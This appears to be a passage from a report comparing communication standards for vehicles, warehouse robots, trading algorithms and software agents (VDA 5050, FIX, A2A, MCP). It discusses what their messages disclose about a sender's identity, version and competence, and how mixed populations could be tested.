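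The European standards body ETSI defines a similar message, plus others for hazards and for objects that a car's sensors have detected. Since 2019, Volkswagen has sold cars in Europe that exchange such messages.

Another SAE standard, J3216, defines four classes of cooperation between vehicles rather than a message format:

- *status-sharing*, where a car reports where it is and what it detects;
- *intent-sharing*, where it reports what it plans to do;
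- *agreement-seeking*, where vehicles settle on a plan together;
- *prescriptive* cooperation, where a car follows instructions from outside, for example from a road authority.

Two cars that meet head-on in a narrow street need the third class, so that one can offer to reverse and the other can accept. The basic US and European messages mostly provide the first class. Robotaxi companies do not appear to use any of these standards to communicate with one another. Broadcasting positions would have helped little in the three-way standoff in Austin, since the cars could presumably already detect one another.

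Gao and colleagues argue that research on connected driving has concentrated on sharing what cars detect and neglected sharing what they plan to do. They propose that cars exchange ordinary sentences, which any car with a suitable language model could interpret, whatever its sensors. A car could report that it is slowing for an unsteady cyclist in under 100 bytes, while the equivalent sensor data would take megabytes.

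Agents can instead share the internal data of their neural networks, but this is riskier in a mixed population. Gao and colleagues warn that two networks with the same design but slightly different training data can represent a scene differently, which can cause errors without any visible fault.

The paper presents an argument and does not test natural language on the road. Misunderstandings in natural language can also go unnoticed, as when two copies of Grok-3 wrote maze coordinates in different orders. To avoid this, cars would need a fixed way to refer to places and times, which is part of the formal standard that natural language was supposed to replace.

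### Warehouse robots under one controller

VDA 5050 is a standard for how warehouse and factory robots from different makers exchange messages with a central program, the *fleet control*, which assigns their work and manages traffic. Two German industry associations publish it, VDA for carmakers and VDMA for machine builders. The standard is voluntary, but a customer can insist on it. In VDA's *Mobile robots for internal material transport* (2024), BMW describes the standard as mandatory for the transport robots it is integrating.

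Version 3.0.0, the current edition of VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), requires each robot to supply a *factsheet* with its maker, serial number, software and hardware versions, size, top speed, maximum load, acceleration and braking. The factsheet also lists the actions and optional message fields that the robot supports. The fleet control has to adapt to each robot's limits and may send only the optional fields on its list. A robot that receives an unsupported field must reject the order and report an error.

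Version 3.0.0 also covers robots that plan their own routes. According to VDA (2026), these robots can share their planned paths with the fleet control, which can use the paths to manage traffic. In some areas, a robot must ask permission before it enters. The fleet control can grant, queue or reject the request, and it can later revoke permission it has granted. If no answer arrives in time, the robot must behave as if the request had not been granted.

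The factsheet gives a robot's maximum braking with a full load, the kind of figure that following cars lack, but an empty robot may brake harder. Suppose two robots travel at 2 m/s, and the one behind reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 m/s². If the robot ahead also brakes at 1 m/s², a 1 m gap is enough. If it brakes at 2 m/s² when empty, the gap has to be 2 m, so a fleet control that relied on the full-load figure would leave too little room.

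VDA 5050 explicitly excludes safety requirements, cybersecurity, procedures for validating a system, and methods for resolving deadlocks. It makes the fleet control responsible for resolving deadlocks, which works if one program has authority over every robot on the site. But the standard defines no messages between two fleet controls, so it would not help if two companies each ran their own robots in the same corridor, the way robotaxi companies share the streets in Austin.

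### Trading programs and their certificates

Many financial firms send orders in a common format called FIX. The industry group that maintains it, FIX Trading Community, no longer releases numbered versions. According to its *FIX Protocol Extension Packs*, the group publishes additions as they are ready, and "FIX Latest" means the format with all additions published so far.

Old versions of FIX are still in use. Klein (2026), in *EMEA Trading Conference 2026*, reports that 4.2 and 4.4 are the only numbered versions that still matter much. The group planned to stop supporting the last numbered release, 5.0 SP2, after which nobody would correct errors in its specification. Some firms still trade with unsupported versions. Two firms usually agree in advance on a subset of FIX Latest and add their own fields, so people settle most differences before the programs exchange a message.

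FIX goes further than the other standards in identifying a program and linking it to a test. Under additions from April 2025, the report a broker sends a client after a trade can name the algorithm the broker used and give a certificate number, which Klein describes as identifying a snapshot of the algorithm in time. If the broker is trying several settings at random, another field records which one it used.

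The client can then find out which tested version of the algorithm handled its order. Other traders do not receive this report, so they cannot use it to adjust to the algorithm. An order also does not show what its sender will do next, which a trader has good reason to keep private.

### One task between two software agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting software agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), another standard, lets one agent give work to another. Google released A2A in April 2025. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that it reached version 1.0 on March 12, 2026, and that more than 150 organisations support it.

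Suppose that a travel-planning agent wants another company's agent to find a route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport without tolls. Under A2A version 1.0, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The route agent's owner publishes an *agent card*, a file at a fixed web address. It gives the agent's name, version and skills and lists the ways to connect to it.
2. The planning agent reads the card and decides whether the skills fit the job.
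3. It goes down the list of connections and takes the first one it can use. Each entry states a version of A2A, so this choice settles the version.
4. It sends its request with that version number attached. If the route agent does not support the version, it returns an error.
5. The route agent opens a task with its own number and reports when the work begins. It can pause to ask for more information or for permission to log in.
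6. The planning agent checks on the task at intervals, keeps a connection open for updates, or gives an address where the route agent can send them.
7. The route agent delivers the route and marks the task as completed. Any further work needs a new task.

A request without a version number counts as version 0.3, so a new agent is treated as an old one if its developer forgets to include the number. An owner can serve both generations by listing every connection twice, once for 1.0 and once for 0.3.

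"Completed" means only that the route agent has declared the work finished. A2A does not check whether the route is correct or avoids tolls. The card lists route planning as a skill but gives no error rate, so an agent that is right 99% of the time and one right 80% of the time could publish the same card. If a job needs five such tasks in a row and their errors are independent, the first agent gets all five right 95% of the time and the second 33%.

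A2A hides each agent's model, tools, memory and plan from the others. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* presents this as a design principle, under which agents cooperate based on the capabilities they declare. This lets companies work together without revealing how their products work, but an owner could also switch an agent to a cheaper model without changing the card that declares its capabilities.

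### When old and new versions of MCP meet

MCP's current revision, dated July 28, 2026, removed the opening exchange in which older programs agreed on a version. Every request now states its version instead. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) lists what happens when a *client*, the program that acts for the agent, contacts a *server*, the program that provides a tool:

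| Client | Server | Result |
|---|---|---|
| old | old | works |
| new | new | works |
| new | old | fails |
| old | new | fails |
| supports both | old or new | works |
| old or new | supports both | works |

Both failures come from mixing versions, since a client and server of the same version work together. When a new client contacts an old server, the server may reject the request, not respond, or carry it out under the old rules. Carrying it out under the old rules is the most dangerous result because the client may not detect the problem, as when Knight Capital's old server acted on a reused flag. For programs on the same computer, MCP recommends that a new client first check which versions the server supports, so that any failure is obvious. An old client cannot switch to the new revision, and the server's error message may be the only explanation the client's user gets.

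Old and new protocol versions will probably remain in use together. According to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, programs built with the official TypeScript software kit keep using the 2025 protocol, even after developers update the kit, unless they choose the new protocol.

### What the messages reveal about the sender

| Standard | Identity | Version | Intention | Abilities | Limits |
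|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE J2735 and ETSI messages | temporary number | not of the driving software | indicators and, in J2735, a rough path | none | size only |
| VDA 5050 | maker and serial number | protocol, software and hardware | planned path | movement, loads and supported actions | speed, braking, size and load |
| FIX | firm and algorithm | tested snapshot, by certificate | the order itself | none, beyond the certificate | none |
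| MCP | name, unverified | protocol and, usually, software | the request itself | available tools | none on quality |
| A2A | name, with an optional signature | protocol and agent | state of the task, but not the plan | list of skills | accepted formats |

The standards mostly specify message formats and include little information about the sender's competence. VDA 5050 is a partial exception because it covers physical abilities in detail, but a robot's top speed does not indicate how well it plans a route or recognises a person. A FIX certificate refers to a test, but the recipient of the certificate number still has to find out what the firm tested and how well the algorithm did.

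### Proposals to fill the gap

An agent could prove its identity with a digital signature. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists signatures among the card's optional fields. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since. Other agents could then keep a record of how that agent behaved, though they would need a separate record for each version. Its owner could also be held to account, just as named operators helped Wikipedia's editors settle conflicts between bots.

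Tested capability ratings would help an agent that has no such record. FIX already has a format for reporting certificates. According to the FIX Trading Community, a report must include the certificate's number and status, the algorithm, and the firm that uses it, and an approved certificate must also name an authorised person. In June 2026 the group published recommended practices for testing and certifying algorithms. Its executive director, Jim Kaye, said that firms had lacked a consistent way to meet the rules and report the results (Mondo Visione, *FIX Releases New Guidelines On Algo Testing And Certification*, 2026). The practices call for a precise definition of each algorithm, a description of the tests, and targets for passing them.

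A single score would still be misleading, because a stronger model can be a worse partner, as in the maze experiments. A useful rating would list results with several kinds of partner, including old and weak ones.

A third proposal is to disclose which model an agent runs on. One MCP feature already allows this. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2026) describes how a server can request text from the client's language model. The server can set priorities from 0 to 1 for intelligence, speed and low cost, and the reply names the model that produced the text. But MCP's maintainers deprecated the feature in July 2026 and may remove it after twelve months.

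A model's name can be useful because some weaknesses come from the model itself, such as Haiku 4.5's tendency to accept forged documents. But two agents that run on the same model can have different instructions, tools and permissions, so the name alone is not enough to rate an agent.

### False, outdated and harmful disclosures

Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) states that servers report their own names and versions, which the protocol does not verify. It advises clients not to change their behaviour because of this information or rely on it for security, so a stronger agent that followed this advice could not use the information to make allowances for a weaker one. A signature doesn't solve the problem, because an owner who saves money by using a weak model has a reason to claim a better one and can sign a false statement.

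A partner can check an agent's claims against its results. Suppose an agent's card claims a 1% error rate, and its partner stops trusting the claim after three errors in 50 tasks. If the true rate is 10%, the partner will catch the false claim 89% of the time. If the claim is true, the partner will wrongly reject it only about 1% of the time. This works for errors the partner can see, but not for losses as hard to notice as those in Project Deal.

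Ratings also go out of date. If a developer releases an update every month and testing takes two weeks, the newest version is unrated about half the time. FIX links each certificate to a snapshot, which at least shows when a rating belongs to an earlier version. A rating can also become outdated when the agent stays the same, because a result with last year's partners may not hold with this year's.

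The most serious objection to disclosure is that a weak agent may be worse off if others know it is weak. A seller's agent that learned a buyer's agent ran on a small model could hold out for a higher price. Making disclosure voluntary would offer little protection. Suppose agents have ratings from 1 to 10, and those rated 8 or above publish theirs. Other agents will then assume that any agent without a published rating is at 7 or below, which gives those at 7 a reason to publish too. This can continue until only the weakest agents have unpublished ratings, and others can then infer that they are weak.

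The risk that others will exploit a disclosed weakness is smaller where both sides want to avoid the same harm, as on the road. Even there, an agent can often disclose a limit without revealing such a weakness. A car could broadcast the hardest it will brake, which is all the car behind needs to choose a gap, without revealing that it always gives way when another car pushes in.

In a market, owners could disclose their agents' ratings to the operator but not to the other traders. The operator could then limit a weak agent's spending or require a person to approve its large deals. VDA 5050 has a similar arrangement, in which robots send their factsheets to the fleet control. The operator would need to be trustworthy, because it could profit from the ratings.

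### Official tests and mixed populations

Among these fields, official rules for markets come closest to requiring tests in a mixed population. Article 10 of the UK's *Capacity and Resilience of Trading Venues*, which derives from an EU rule, requires trading venues to have their members certify, before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, that they have tested it to avoid causing disorderly trading. Members must also explain how they tested it. Venues must offer a place to test, which may be a simulation that reproduces the real market as closely as possible, including disorderly conditions.

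The firm that owns the algorithm makes the declaration. On a form from the trading venue operator TP ICAP (2023), for instance, the participant lists its algorithms and certifies that it tests them itself. Only the firm's own updates can require it to certify again. If a rival replaces its algorithm, the mix of algorithms in the market changes, but the firm does not have to repeat its tests.

The rules do not explicitly require tests against other firms' current algorithms. According to the recitals published on EUR-Lex, venues must keep their test systems strictly separate from live trading or allow testing only outside trading hours. This protects the market, but the test may then leave out the programs an algorithm will meet in live trading. A co-chair of FIX's algorithm group told A-Team Insight that an algorithm's interaction with other firms' algorithms is a key factor. Replaying old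 market data cannot test this, because the recorded traders do not react to the new algorithm.

Under United Nations rules, regulators approve road vehicles one manufacturer's type at a time. A UN working party approved a draft global regulation on automated driving in January 2026. It relies on the manufacturer's case that the system is safe, together with audits, tests and monitoring on the road. Manufacturers must consider other road users, but the draft does not appear to require a test in which two companies' driving systems meet. Aviation researchers have gone further by simulating mixed pairs of TCAS units.

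In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST began an initiative on AI agent standards that covers interoperability, security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre has also proposed a project on how organisations identify agents and control what they may do. This work addresses agents' identity and permissions more directly than how well they work with weaker agents. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so the initiative does not in itself require anyone to test mixed populations of agents.

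In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain why such tests are hard to arrange. One organisation can test all the agents it controls, but several organisations sharing an environment need common rules, and no central authority can set those rules on the open internet. Reid and colleagues name multi-agent evaluation and agent identity standards as gaps for researchers and standards bodies to fill.

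Manufacturers have shown that they can test their products together voluntarily. Fraunhofer IML's *Saying Goodbye to Communication Problems* describes the fourth "AGV Mesh-Up", an event in Dortmund where companies and research institutes tried out their robots and control software with VDA 5050. Such an event can show whether the products process one another's messages correctly, but it would also have to include narrow corridors, lost connections and robots with worn brakes to show whether they are safe together.

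The number of combinations makes testing difficult, but a regulator would not have to test them all at once. Suppose four robotaxi companies each have three software versions on the road. The 12 versions form 66 pairs. When one company releases another version, it adds only 12 pairs, and the regulator could make that company responsible for testing them. Testing in pairs would still miss standoffs that arise only among three makes, like the one in Austin. The 12 versions form 220 groups of three, so the regulator would have to choose the groups most likely to meet.
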